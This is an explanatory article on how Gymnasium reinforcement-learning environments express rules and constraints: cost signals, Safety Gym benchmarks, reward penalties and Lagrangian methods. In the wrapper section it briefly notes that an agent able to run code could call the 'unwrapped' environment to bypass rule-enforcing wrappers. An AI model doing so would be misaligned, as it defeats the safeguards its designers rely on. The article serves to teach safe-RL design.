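# Reinforcement-learning environments with built-in rules: how constraints reach the agent through the Gymnasium interface

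## The environment interface and the constrained problem behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. It acts in an environment, which is usually software, such as a simulated robot, a game, or a set of office tools that a language model operates. Researchers write most environments to a shared interface so that one learning algorithm can run on many of them. OpenAI released the interface that became the standard, OpenAI Gym, in 2016. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium.

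Many tasks have rules as well as goals. A warehouse robot should fetch boxes quickly while keeping out of the lane where people walk. A developer can write such a rule into the environment, but Gymnasium has no dedicated place for it, so each developer has to choose where to put it. Depending on that choice, the agent may learn to follow the rule, keep breaking it while the environment only logs the violations, or be unable to break it at all. Most of the evidence on how these choices turn out comes from simulated robots, and environments for language-model agents that use tools are newer.

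### The loop between agent and environment

A Gymnasium environment is a Python object with two main functions. The reset function puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. The step function carries out one action and returns the result, and only this function moves the simulation forward. An episode is one run of the environment, from a reset to the end.

Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* introduces the loop with CartPole, a small simulation in which the agent must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each observation is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 500 steps.

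Each environment also defines an action space, which describes the valid inputs to step, and an observation space, which describes the observations the environment returns. CartPole's action space contains the integers 0 and 1. A robot arm would more likely use a "Box", an array of real numbers with upper and lower bounds, and Gymnasium also has a "Text" space for strings. An action space excludes some actions, but it describes the format of an action and normally stays the same throughout an episode. A fixed action space cannot express a rule that depends on the current state, such as "do not push right when the cart is close to the edge".

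*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) relates the two functions to a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts on incomplete information. The environment has a state s. When the agent takes action a, step draws a new state s′ from the transition probabilities T(s, a), draws an observation from O(s′), and computes the reward R(s, a, s′). The environment's code can test a rule against the full state, including facts missing from the agent's observations.

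The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy. (Some software products use the same word for a rule; in reinforcement learning it does not have that sense.) *OpenAI Gym* (2016) gives the aim as the highest expected total reward per episode, reached in as few episodes as possible. Most algorithms work with a discounted version of that total, the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 (often 0.99) that makes later rewards count for less.

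### What one call to step returns

In code, a single step looks like this:

```
observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

The observation is the next input to the policy, and the reward is a single number. Terminated and truncated are true-or-false flags that mark the end of an episode. Info is a free-form dictionary of named values. Farama Foundation's *Env*, the interface's reference page, describes these values as auxiliary diagnostic information. Examples are performance metrics, variables that the observation leaves out, and the individual terms that add up to the reward.

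The two flags mark different ways an episode can end. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, such as the pole having fallen or the robot being at its goal. Truncation is a cut-off from outside the task, typically a time limit. Older versions of the interface returned one flag, "done", for both. Version 0.26 split it in two, as Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* records, because learning algorithms have to treat the two cases differently.

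Termination and truncation affect how algorithms estimate value, the expected discounted reward still to come from a state. After termination no more reward can come, so the algorithm sets the future value to zero. After truncation the agent could have kept collecting reward, so the algorithm uses its own estimate of the final state's value. In CartPole with γ = 0.99, a policy that could balance the pole forever would have a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The learning target for its last step is 1 if the episode terminates there and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if it is truncated.

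Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect on behaviour with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent may learn to cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish line truncates the episode instead, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is somewhat slower but makes the last stretch safer.

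Libraries differ in which flag they set when an agent breaks a rule. The *Env* page gives moving into lava as an example of termination, but it also allows truncation when an agent physically goes out of bounds. In *CoRL*, a toolkit from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, "terminated" means that the agent has either met its goal or violated a constraint (Merrick, Heiner and colleagues, 2023). pyRDDLGym, a library that builds environments from formal planning descriptions, uses "truncated" for violations of conditions on the state, according to its *Getting Started* documentation. The difference matters because, by the arithmetic above, an agent that breaks a rule under CoRL's convention forfeits its future reward when rewards are positive. Under pyRDDLGym's convention, an algorithm that handles truncation in the usual way estimates value as if the episode had continued.

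A standard algorithm learns from observations, actions, rewards and episode endings, and makes little use of the info dictionary. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, from the popular algorithm library Stable-Baselines3, shows this in its training loop. The loop stores observations, actions, rewards and markers for the start of each episode, and the algorithm later updates its policy from that store. To handle time limits, the loop reads two entries in info, a truncation flag and the final observation, and adds the discounted value estimate to the last reward. Otherwise it uses info for logging. An entry named "cost" would never reach the policy update, and an agent that kept hitting a wall would learn nothing from collision entries in info.

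An environment's author cannot easily fix this in the environment. OpenAI Gym deliberately left the agent's interface unspecified, so an algorithm does not have to read any particular entry.

None of the five values that step returns is for a constraint. Gymnasium also has an alternative interface closer to the mathematics, FuncEnv, which has separate functions for the initial state, transition, observation, reward and terminal state, but none for cost. A sixth return value looks unlikely in the near term because it would break every program that expects five, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* presented that version, released in October 2024, as the last breaking change for the foreseeable future. The newest version in Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, 1.3.0 of 22 April 2026, lists no change to what step returns.

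### Wrappers

An author can use a wrapper to add a rule to an existing environment without rewriting it. A wrapper is a layer of code around the environment that changes what goes in or comes out. Farama Foundation's *Wrappers* lists three common uses, which are changing actions before they reach the environment and changing the observations or rewards it returns. A more general kind of wrapper can replace the whole step function, so it can also change the two flags and info.

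A wrapper can add a speed limit to a walking robot's environment. It receives the agent's action and passes it to the inner environment's step function, which returns the usual five values. The wrapper then reads the robot's velocity from the simulator and compares it with the limit. If the robot is too fast, the wrapper can write a cost of 1 into info, subtract 10 from the reward or set terminated to true. It then returns its own five values. The wrapped environment still has the standard Gymnasium interface, so any algorithm that could run on the original can run on it.

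Wrappers nest inside one another. The function that creates Gymnasium environments already applies several by default, including one for the time limit and one that makes sure reset comes before step. The order of the layers can matter a good deal for rules. Suppose one wrapper converts actions from a range of 0 to 1 into a robot's range of −1 to 1, and another forbids any value above 0.8 on the robot's scale. The rule has to sit inside the converting layer. Outside it, the rule would apply the limit to the unconverted action and block some harmless ones, such as 0.85, which is only 0.7 on the robot's scale.

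Code can also easily bypass a wrapper. Every environment has an `unwrapped` attribute that gives direct access to the base environment, and calling `step` there skips any rules the wrappers apply. A simulated robot's policy only outputs numbers, so the rules hold as long as the programmer's own code doesn't do this. But an agent that can write and run code in the same process could in principle use the attribute itself.

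### The constrained Markov decision process

Wrappers and return values are the software side of the matter. On the mathematical side, most research on rules in reinforcement learning starts from the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which the literature credits to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. In the notation of Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, a CMDP consists of:

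- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state;
- a reward function r and a discount factor γ, as before;
- a cost function c, which assigns a non-negative number to each state and action;
- a budget d, the amount of cost that the problem allows.

The task is to find a policy that solves

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

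The symbol E stands for the expected value, an average over the randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the policy's choices. In CRAX, the cost is 1 on any step when a robot exceeds its speed limit. Other CRAX tasks use graded costs, such as one that grows as the robot rises above a permitted height. A problem can have several rules. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives each cost function its own threshold, and an acceptable policy must stay within all of them.

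This formulation is appealing partly because cost adds up over time exactly as reward does, so an algorithm can estimate future cost by the same method it uses for future reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that when reward and cost use the same discount factor, the value of their weighted sum equals the weighted sum of their values. Methods that turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty depend on this property.

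The formula discounts costs, but the experiments do not. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start, which is an odd way to treat a collision. Tomilin and colleagues report the undiscounted cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, and call a policy safe if that average stays below 25. They measure it on the final policy. A CMDP in its basic form likewise constrains the trained policy but does not limit violations during training.

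### Average, per-episode and per-step limits

A policy with an average cost of 20 per episode satisfies a budget of 25, however the cost is distributed across episodes. One policy might incur a cost of 20 in every episode, while another incurs none in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth. The two may be equally acceptable if the cost measures wear on a motor, but not if it measures contact with people. Researchers therefore also use limits that must hold in every episode or at every step.

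| Limit | Condition | Where a check can run |
|---|---|---|
| On average | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d | In the learning algorithm, across many episodes |
| In every episode | c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d with probability 1 | In the environment, with a running total |
| At every step | cₜ ≤ ξ with probability 1, for a threshold ξ | In each call to step |

The last column follows from what each condition refers to. An average limit is a property of the policy over many runs, so no single call to step can show whether it holds. The environment can only report the cost and leave the algorithm to enforce the budget. With a per-step limit, the environment has enough information to detect a breach immediately, and sometimes to prevent it.

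*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) associates cumulative limits with quantities such as energy use, and per-step limits with avoiding accidents. Its per-step limit requires the expected cost in each state to stay below a threshold. Because the expected cost is an average, the limit still permits an occasional bad outcome. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is much stricter, requiring the limits to hold with probability 1 even during training. Its examples of per-step limits are planetary exploration and healthcare, where a mistake during learning may be irreversible.

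The three kinds of limit are equivalent when the limit is zero. Since cost is never negative, an expected total of zero requires a total of zero in every episode (leaving aside events of probability zero), and so zero cost at every step. The choice between them matters once a designer tolerates some violation.

A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of a violation. Suppose each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, without discounting. The chance of ever entering an unsafe state is then at most the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the formulations. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of any violation at or below 1%. However, a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of entering a hazard and then staying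 there for 500 steps has an expected number of 5.

### Governance, and the five places for a constraint

The CMDP supplies a cost function and a budget, but a working environment needs more: a rule, code that detects a breach, a consequence for the breach, and a record of it. Together, these can be called "governance". For the walking robot, the rule is the speed limit, the code compares the simulator's velocity with that limit, the consequence might be a cost of 1, and the record is the entry in info or in a log file.

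Some rule violations are harder to detect than others. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit constraints, which have a formula that code can evaluate, from implicit ones, where the system is too complex for an accurate formula and a learned function has to check for violations. For example, a speed limit is an explicit constraint, while "do not mislead the customer" is implicit.

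The cost in CRAX depends on the current state and the action, so code that can read both can test the rule before the action takes effect. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) lets the cost depend on the next state as well, so code can test such a rule in advance only if it can predict that state. A careful record therefore distinguishes attempted violations that the software stopped from violations that took effect.

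The consequence is where designs differ most. Given the shape of the step call, a constraint can enter in five places:

1. The environment can report a separate cost alongside the reward, as OpenAI's Safety Gym benchmark does, for algorithms designed to use it.
2. It can subtract a penalty from the reward, which every standard algorithm already learns from.
3. It can add information about the rule to the observation, such as the distance to a hazard or the budget that remains, so that the policy can take it into account.
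4. Code on the path of the action can rule out forbidden actions before the agent chooses (an action mask), or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe (a shield).
5. The environment can end the episode when a violation occurs, through either the terminated or the truncated flag.

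## Reporting violations as a separate cost signal

When an environment reports cost separately, the reward can measure task performance alone, and an algorithm built for constrained problems can apply the budget to the cost. Tomilin and colleagues credit OpenAI's Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, with establishing the common tasks researchers use to compare such algorithms.

### Why keep cost out of the reward

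OpenAI's post announcing *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the developer fixes the fine before training and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable behaviour. With a constraint, the developer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

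The fine is hard to choose because it depends on the fare. Suppose careful driving completes 10 trips a day, and reckless driving completes 15 with one collision. At 20 per trip, careful driving earns 200 and reckless driving earns 300 minus the fine, so the fine has to exceed 100 for careful driving to earn more. If the fare doubles, the fine has to exceed 200, even though the acceptable collision rate is the same.

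In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argue that a designer cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a fixed penalty does not address safety during training, even when the final policy is safe. They claim that constraints solve both problems, but whether constraints solve the second depends on the algorithm because, as they acknowledge, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does not by itself describe how to stay within the budget while learning.

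A common objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can make an agent unsafe, just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. They also conjecture, but do not test, that costs transfer between tasks more easily than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

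Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps safety apart from the task, treating the two as goals to trade off. Ray and colleagues prefer constraints because reducing cost beyond a certain point usually no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and the budget can mark that point. This reasoning fits motor wear better than injuries. Under a budget of 25, a policy with a cost of 24 is as acceptable as one with a cost of 0, so the agent has no incentive to reduce the cost further.

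### Two conventions for the step call

Safety Gym kept the ordinary Gym step call, which in 2019 still returned four values:

```
next_observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

Safety Gym puts the costs in the info dictionary. Each kind of unsafe interaction has its own entry, such as `cost_hazards`, and the `cost` entry combines them. Depending on the settings, `cost` is either their sum or a 0/1 indicator of whether any of them was above zero.

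Safety-Gymnasium, which came out in 2023, returns six values, with the cost between the reward and the two flags:

```
obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

Safety Gym's convention works with any algorithm written for the Gym interface of its day, but a standard algorithm ignores the cost entry in info without warning. If the environment returns six values instead, ordinary Gymnasium code, which expects five, stops with an error on the first step. This is inconvenient, but the developer notices the cost immediately and has to decide what to do with it. Code that reads the return values by index is an exception, because it would find the cost where it expects the terminated flag and could treat every violation as the end of an episode.

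Safety-Gymnasium's `SafetyGymnasium2Gymnasium` wrapper moves the cost into info and returns the standard five values, and its `Gymnasium2SafetyGymnasium` wrapper does the reverse. A developer can convert an environment to the standard form, apply ordinary Gymnasium wrappers, and convert it back, but the wrappers in between need checking. For example, a wrapper that repeats each action four times might add up the four rewards but return only the last info dictionary, which would lose the costs of the first three steps.

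Safety Gym is now hard to use with current software because it runs the physics simulator through the Python package mujoco-py. According to Safety-Gymnasium's comparison of libraries, mujoco-py's code last changed in November 2021, and Safety Gym depends on a version from October 2019. Farama Foundation's *Misc Wrappers* describes a compatibility wrapper that converts the old four-value call to the new one, with a warning that some information may be lost.

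The algorithm library OmniSafe expects the six-value form. Its adapter for Safety-Gymnasium belongs to a general class named CMDP. The adapter passes the action to the environment, converts the five numerical results into the format its neural networks use, and returns them with info in the same order. OmniSafe's algorithms therefore receive a cost at every step without searching info for it. Supporting this form takes little work. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), a set of nine industrial planning environments, adds a CMDP wrapper of fewer than 50 lines to standard Gymnasium environments.

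An environment can also keep five return values but make the reward a list of numbers. Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium is a standardized API and a suite of environments* describes a library for multi-objective learning that works this way. The machine-learning library ALF does the same for Safety Gym, using a wrapper that reads the cost from info and returns three rewards: the task reward, the negative of the cost, and a 1 when the robot reaches its goal.

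An algorithm designed for a single reward usually can't use such a list, so MO-Gymnasium provides a wrapper, `LinearReward`, that returns a weighted sum of the entries. With weights of 1 and 10, a task reward of 3 and a cost entry of −1 give 3 − 10 = −7. This turns the constraint back into a fixed penalty, but an algorithm that uses the whole list can still apply a budget to the cost entry.

### The Safety Gym benchmark

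In each Safety Gym environment, one of three simulated robots has to complete a task on a cluttered floor. Point moves in a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it has to coordinate both to turn and to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and has to learn to walk before it can complete a task.

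The tasks are Goal (move to a series of positions), Button (press whichever button is highlighted) and Push (push a box to a series of positions). Five kinds of object can carry a cost:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not enter.
- Vases are fragile blocks that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Buttons carry a cost when the robot presses the wrong one.
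- Gremlins are moving objects that the robot has to keep clear of.

Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. The nine environments at level 0 contain no unsafe objects, so a researcher can first check that an algorithm learns the task. The 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 have constraints, and level 2 is more crowded. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, which prevents the agent from memorising a safe route. Some objects have no rule attached, such as the vase in the level 1 Goal environments, which the robot can hit without adding to the cost signal.

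The benchmark environments use the 0/1 form of cost. A step with any unsafe interactions has a combined cost of 1, regardless of their type or number. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, so an agent may be in violation for an average of 2.5% of its steps. The environments do not contain this budget; Ray and colleagues leave the threshold to the human designer and the form of the constraint to the algorithm.

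In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms and received no information about cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty whose weight, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) solves a small constrained optimization problem at every policy update. The researchers trained each algorithm three times per environment, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. They also recorded the average cost over all of training to measure safety during learning.

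The table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over the 18 constrained environments and scaled so that PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Total reward | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the budget but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, since PPO earned some of its reward by breaking the rules. CPO kept more of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. The 2017 paper that introduced CPO had instead found it better than Lagrangian methods at enforcing constraints. Ray and colleagues suspected that approximation errors in CPO's updates mattered more in these harder environments. They had also left out a learned failure predictor used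 in the original work, and they cautioned that no algorithm was at its best with their hand-tuned settings.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's reward with Point but only 0.054 with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO did learn to control Doggo, so the difficulty was in learning to walk and avoid objects at the same time.

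These results are now mainly of historical interest. Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, extended the benchmark with two more robots, speed limits, camera input and multi-agent tasks. Later comparisons include newer algorithms and far longer training.

### Writing a cost function

The simplest cost is an event: 1 if the agent broke the rule on this step and 0 otherwise. A graded cost instead grows with the size of the breach. CRAX's formulas cover most of the common forms:

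| Form | CRAX task | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Velocity (default) | w if v > τ, otherwise 0 |
| Amount over a limit | Velocity (alternative) | w × max(0, v − τ) |
| Scaled amount over a limit | Height | w × max(0, h − h_max) / δ |
| Depth inside a zone | Goal and Push, round hazards | c × max(0, 1 − distance/radius), summed over hazards |
| Squared depth | Pathway | β × max(0, 1 − distance/radius)², for the deepest foot in each hazard, summed over hazards |
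| Count | Lift | β × number of restricted feet touching the floor |

Here v is speed, τ the speed limit and h the robot's height. The constants w, c, β and δ set the scale.

The choice between an event cost and a graded cost changes which behaviour the budget allows. CRAX's four-legged Ant robot has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second at the easiest level. With w = 1, the event cost is 1 per step whether the robot runs at 2.72 or 4.62 metres per second, while the graded cost is 0.1 per step at the lower speed and 2 at the higher. A budget of 25 therefore allows 25 steps over the limit at any speed under the event cost. Under the graded cost, it allows 250 steps at 2.72 but only 12 at 4.62.

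An event cost therefore suits a rule where the main concern is whether the agent breaks it, such as a ban on touching a person, while a graded cost suits a rule where the harm grows with the size of the breach. A graded cost can also help an agent learn. If the robot slows from 4.62 to 3, its graded cost drops from 2 to 0.38, but its event cost stays at 1 until its speed is below the limit.

Squaring the depth reduces the cost of small errors even further. In Pathway, a two-legged robot has to step around hazard zones. With β = 1, a foot halfway from the edge of a zone to its centre incurs a cost of 0.25, and a foot a tenth of the way in incurs 0.01. Pathway also adds a one-off cost for falling. A fall ends the episode, so without this cost an agent could keep its total cost low by falling before it reached most of the hazards.

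Ray and colleagues, Tomilin and colleagues, and Ramanujam and colleagues all use a budget of 25, although their costs have different scales. In CRAX, even PPO, which ignores costs, ended training within this budget on the easiest levels of Height and Pathway, so the constraint had no effect there. Training an unconstrained agent first is a useful check on a new cost function, because if that agent stays within the budget, the environment cannot show whether a constrained algorithm works.

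A constraint has the most effect where it conflicts with the reward. The reward in Height is forward speed, plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. It does not depend on height, so only the cost reflects the low ceiling. The conflict is more direct in Circle, where the robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle at a target radius. At the hardest level, that radius lies outside the permitted area. Tomilin and colleagues show a PPO agent that stays outside the boundary for an entire episode.

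SafeOR-Gym's costs are more complicated because industrial plans have many rules. In one environment, the agent schedules batches in a chemical plant, and the cost at each step is

C = C_low + C_high + C_equipment + λ × C_correction.

The first two terms add 1 for each stored material below its minimum or above its maximum. Raw materials have no such minimum; if they run out, the environment buys more and subtracts the price from the reward. C_equipment adds 1 for each piece of missing equipment that a running task needs. C_correction measures attempted violations, which are requests the plant cannot carry out. For example, if the agent requests a batch of 80 units and there is only enough material for 50, the environment makes 50 and adds 30 to this term.

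The formula adds counts of events to quantities of material, and λ sets their relative weight. With λ = 1, that single correction of 30 would exceed the budget of 25, while an overfull tank would add 1 to the cost however much it overflowed. Choosing λ is like choosing the collision penalty for the self-driving car. With a separate cost, the designer no longer has to set the trade-off between task and safety, but adding several rules together creates new trade-offs between the rules.

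A designer also has to decide which failures to count as violations. SafeOR-Gym treats unmet electricity demand as a cost in its environment for planning new power stations, but as a deduction from the reward in its environment for scheduling existing generators. A constrained agent therefore has to keep shortages within a budget when planning, but when scheduling it can accept a shortage if that lowers the reward less than running another generator would.

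### One cost or several

When an environment adds its costs together, many small breaches can hide a rare serious one. Suppose a warehouse robot must not bump into shelves or hit people, and has a total cost budget of 25 per episode. Policy A bumps a shelf 24 times per episode and never hits anyone. Policy B bumps a shelf 14 times per episode and hits a person in one episode out of ten.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
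|---|---|---|
| Shelf bumps per episode | 24 | 14 |
| People hit per episode | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum, each event costing 1 | 24 | 14.1 |
| Sum, each person hit costing 100 | 24 | 24 |

If every event costs 1, both policies meet the budget and B looks much safer. If hitting a person costs 100, they look equally safe. Policy B breaks the budget only if that cost exceeds 110, and even then the agent can get back within budget by bumping into fewer shelves. Even at a cost of 1,000 per person hit, a robot that never bumped into a shelf could hit someone once in 40 episodes and stay within budget.

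Separate costs with separate budgets avoid this. If the limits are 25 shelf bumps and 0.001 people hit per episode, policy A passes, while policy B hits 100 times as many people as the second limit allows. Bumping fewer shelves no longer makes up for that. Safety Gym's 0/1 combined cost loses even more information than a sum, because hitting a shelf and a person in the same step costs the same as hitting only the shelf.

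Much of the standard software works with a single cost. Ray and colleagues combined all of Safety Gym's rules into one constraint for their experiments, although the environments report each kind of violation separately. Safety-Gymnasium's step call returns one cost, which OmniSafe's adapter passes on. PowerZooJax, a library of power-system environments, has one wrapper that returns a list of costs and another that returns a single cost for use with OmniSafe.

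Using several costs takes more work because the developer has to choose a budget for each rule, and a Lagrangian algorithm has to estimate a future cost and adjust a multiplier for each. Very rare events also remain hard to measure. A policy that hits a person once in 1,000 episodes has about an 88% chance of hitting no one in 128 test episodes, the number used in CRAX. A separate cost would expose policy B quickly, but confirming that a policy meets the limit of 0.001 would take thousands of episodes.

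Even when the algorithm can use only one cost, the environment can keep a separate entry for each rule in `info`. The algorithm then learns from the combined cost, and a developer can still search the log for collisions with people.

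## Subtracting violations from the reward

A penalty subtracted from the reward affects any algorithm that maximises reward, including those that don't read a separate cost. The penalty can stay fixed throughout training, or the algorithm can adjust it until the average cost meets a budget.

### The case for a fixed penalty

A developer can add a fixed penalty in a wrapper with one extra line:

```
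obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
reward = reward - 10 * info["cost"]
```

The developer needs no special algorithm and no extra neural network to predict future cost.

Many rewards already contain penalties. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a typical reward for a simulated walking robot, which adds forward speed and a bonus for staying alive, and subtracts penalties for energy use and for the force of the feet hitting the ground. A designer could add a penalty for breaking a speed limit as another term.

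A large enough penalty also deters violations. If breaking a rule never gains the agent more than 4, a penalty of 5 makes every violation a loss. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that, when extra information is added to the state, every optimal policy meets the limit on average cost if the penalty is above a certain finite value. It also proves that an infinite penalty is equivalent to requiring every episode to stay within the limit.

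Some experimental evidence suggests that the penalty need not be exact. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent had to explore a small grid world as widely as possible while meeting a safety constraint. The researchers varied the penalty over several orders of magnitude, and the agent explored about as widely with any penalty large enough to make it meet the constraint. A rival method with an adjustable penalty kept oscillating around the limit, even after tuning. However, the agent had no task reward to gain by breaking the rule, so the result may not carry over to a robot that saves time by driving through a hazard.

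The proof concerns the best policy under a given penalty, but an agent has to find that policy by trial and error. Suppose an untrained robot earns 2 per episode when it moves around and hits 10 obstacles, while a skilled one would earn 50 and hit one. With a penalty of 5 per obstacle, the skilled robot scores 45, a robot that stands still scores 0, and the untrained robot scores −48. Because standing still scores higher than moving without skill, the robot may learn to stand still long before it learns to steer.

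*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports a similar failure in Ant-Circle, where a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a circle under a safety constraint. The researchers trained the robot with fixed penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. With a coefficient of 1, it maximised its reward but violated the constraint heavily. With a coefficient of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

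### Two routes and a budget of 0.3

A fixed penalty can fail even when the agent learns perfectly. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes on each trip. The short route gives a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1, and the long route gives a reward of 6 and has no cost. The average cost must not exceed 0.3 per trip.

If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its average cost is p. Reward increases with p, so the best policy takes the short route as often as the budget allows, which is 30% of the time. Its average reward is then 7.2 per trip.

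Now replace the budget with a fixed penalty for each unit of cost:

| Fixed penalty | Short route, after penalty | Long route | Best policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | Always short | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Any mixture | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Always long | 0 |

No fixed penalty singles out the 30% policy as the best one. With a penalty below 4, the robot always takes the short route and exceeds the budget more than threefold. With a penalty above 4, it always takes the long route and earns 6 instead of 7.2. At exactly 4, every mixture of the two routes scores 6, so the 30% policy only ties with the others.

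*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best constrained policy.

The problem is less severe when the agent has many options in between. Suppose the robot could choose a route with any cost c from 0 to 1 and earn a reward of 6 + 4√c. With a penalty λ of at least 2, it would choose c = (2/λ)². A penalty of 3.65 would give the required cost of 0.3, while 3 would give 0.44 and 5 would give 0.16. The designer would usually still have to find the right penalty by training the agent several times with different values.

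### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

The Lagrangian method automates this search by adjusting the penalty weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to meet the budget d. With J_r for the policy's expected total reward and J_c for its expected total cost, the problem in the form used by Ray and colleagues is

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r − λ(J_c − d).

If a policy's cost is over budget, J_c − d is positive, and increasing λ can make the expression as low as we like. If the cost is under budget, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The solution to this max-min problem is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

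In practice, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average cost per episode.
3. Raise λ if this average is above d, and lower it if the average is below d, but never below zero.
4. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

A common rule for step 3 is

new λ = max(0, old λ + learning rate × (average cost − d)).

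With a budget of 25, a multiplier of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.02, an average cost of 40 over the latest episodes raises the multiplier to 0.5 + 0.02 × (40 − 25) = 0.8. If the next batch has an average cost of 20, the multiplier falls to 0.8 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.7.

PPO-Lagrangian applies the multiplier to advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Suppose cutting a corner brings 2 more reward than average (its reward advantage) and 3 more cost (its cost advantage). With λ = 0.5, the combined advantage is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the update makes cutting the corner more likely. With λ = 0.8, the combined advantage is 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, so the update makes the action less likely.

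If rewards vary by hundreds and costs by one or two, a multiplier of 1 has almost no effect. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots from images and instructions, deals with this by normalising reward and cost separately before combining them. It compares several attempts at the same task. With a fixed weight of 1, an attempt with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3 would score 7 and beat a safe attempt with a reward of 6, even if the budget allowed a cost of only 1. *SafeDojo* uses a Lagrange multiplier instead of a fixed weight so that the budget affects the comparison.

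In the two-route example, the multiplier never settles. Suppose the robot always takes the route that scores higher at the current multiplier, and updates the multiplier after each trip with a learning rate of 1. The multiplier starts at 3.95, so the robot takes the short route. That trip has a cost of 1, which raises the multiplier by 0.7 to 4.65. Three trips on the long route then lower it by 0.3 each, to 3.75, and the robot takes the short route again. After 10 trips, the robot has taken the short route three times and the multiplier is back at 3.95. The average cost is 0.3 and the average reward is 7.2, as required.

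However, the robot meets the budget only while the updates continue. If the developer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot will always take the same route, either the short one or the long one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multiplier part of the state and continuing to update it while the agent runs. They prove that the agent's actions then follow the best constrained policy.

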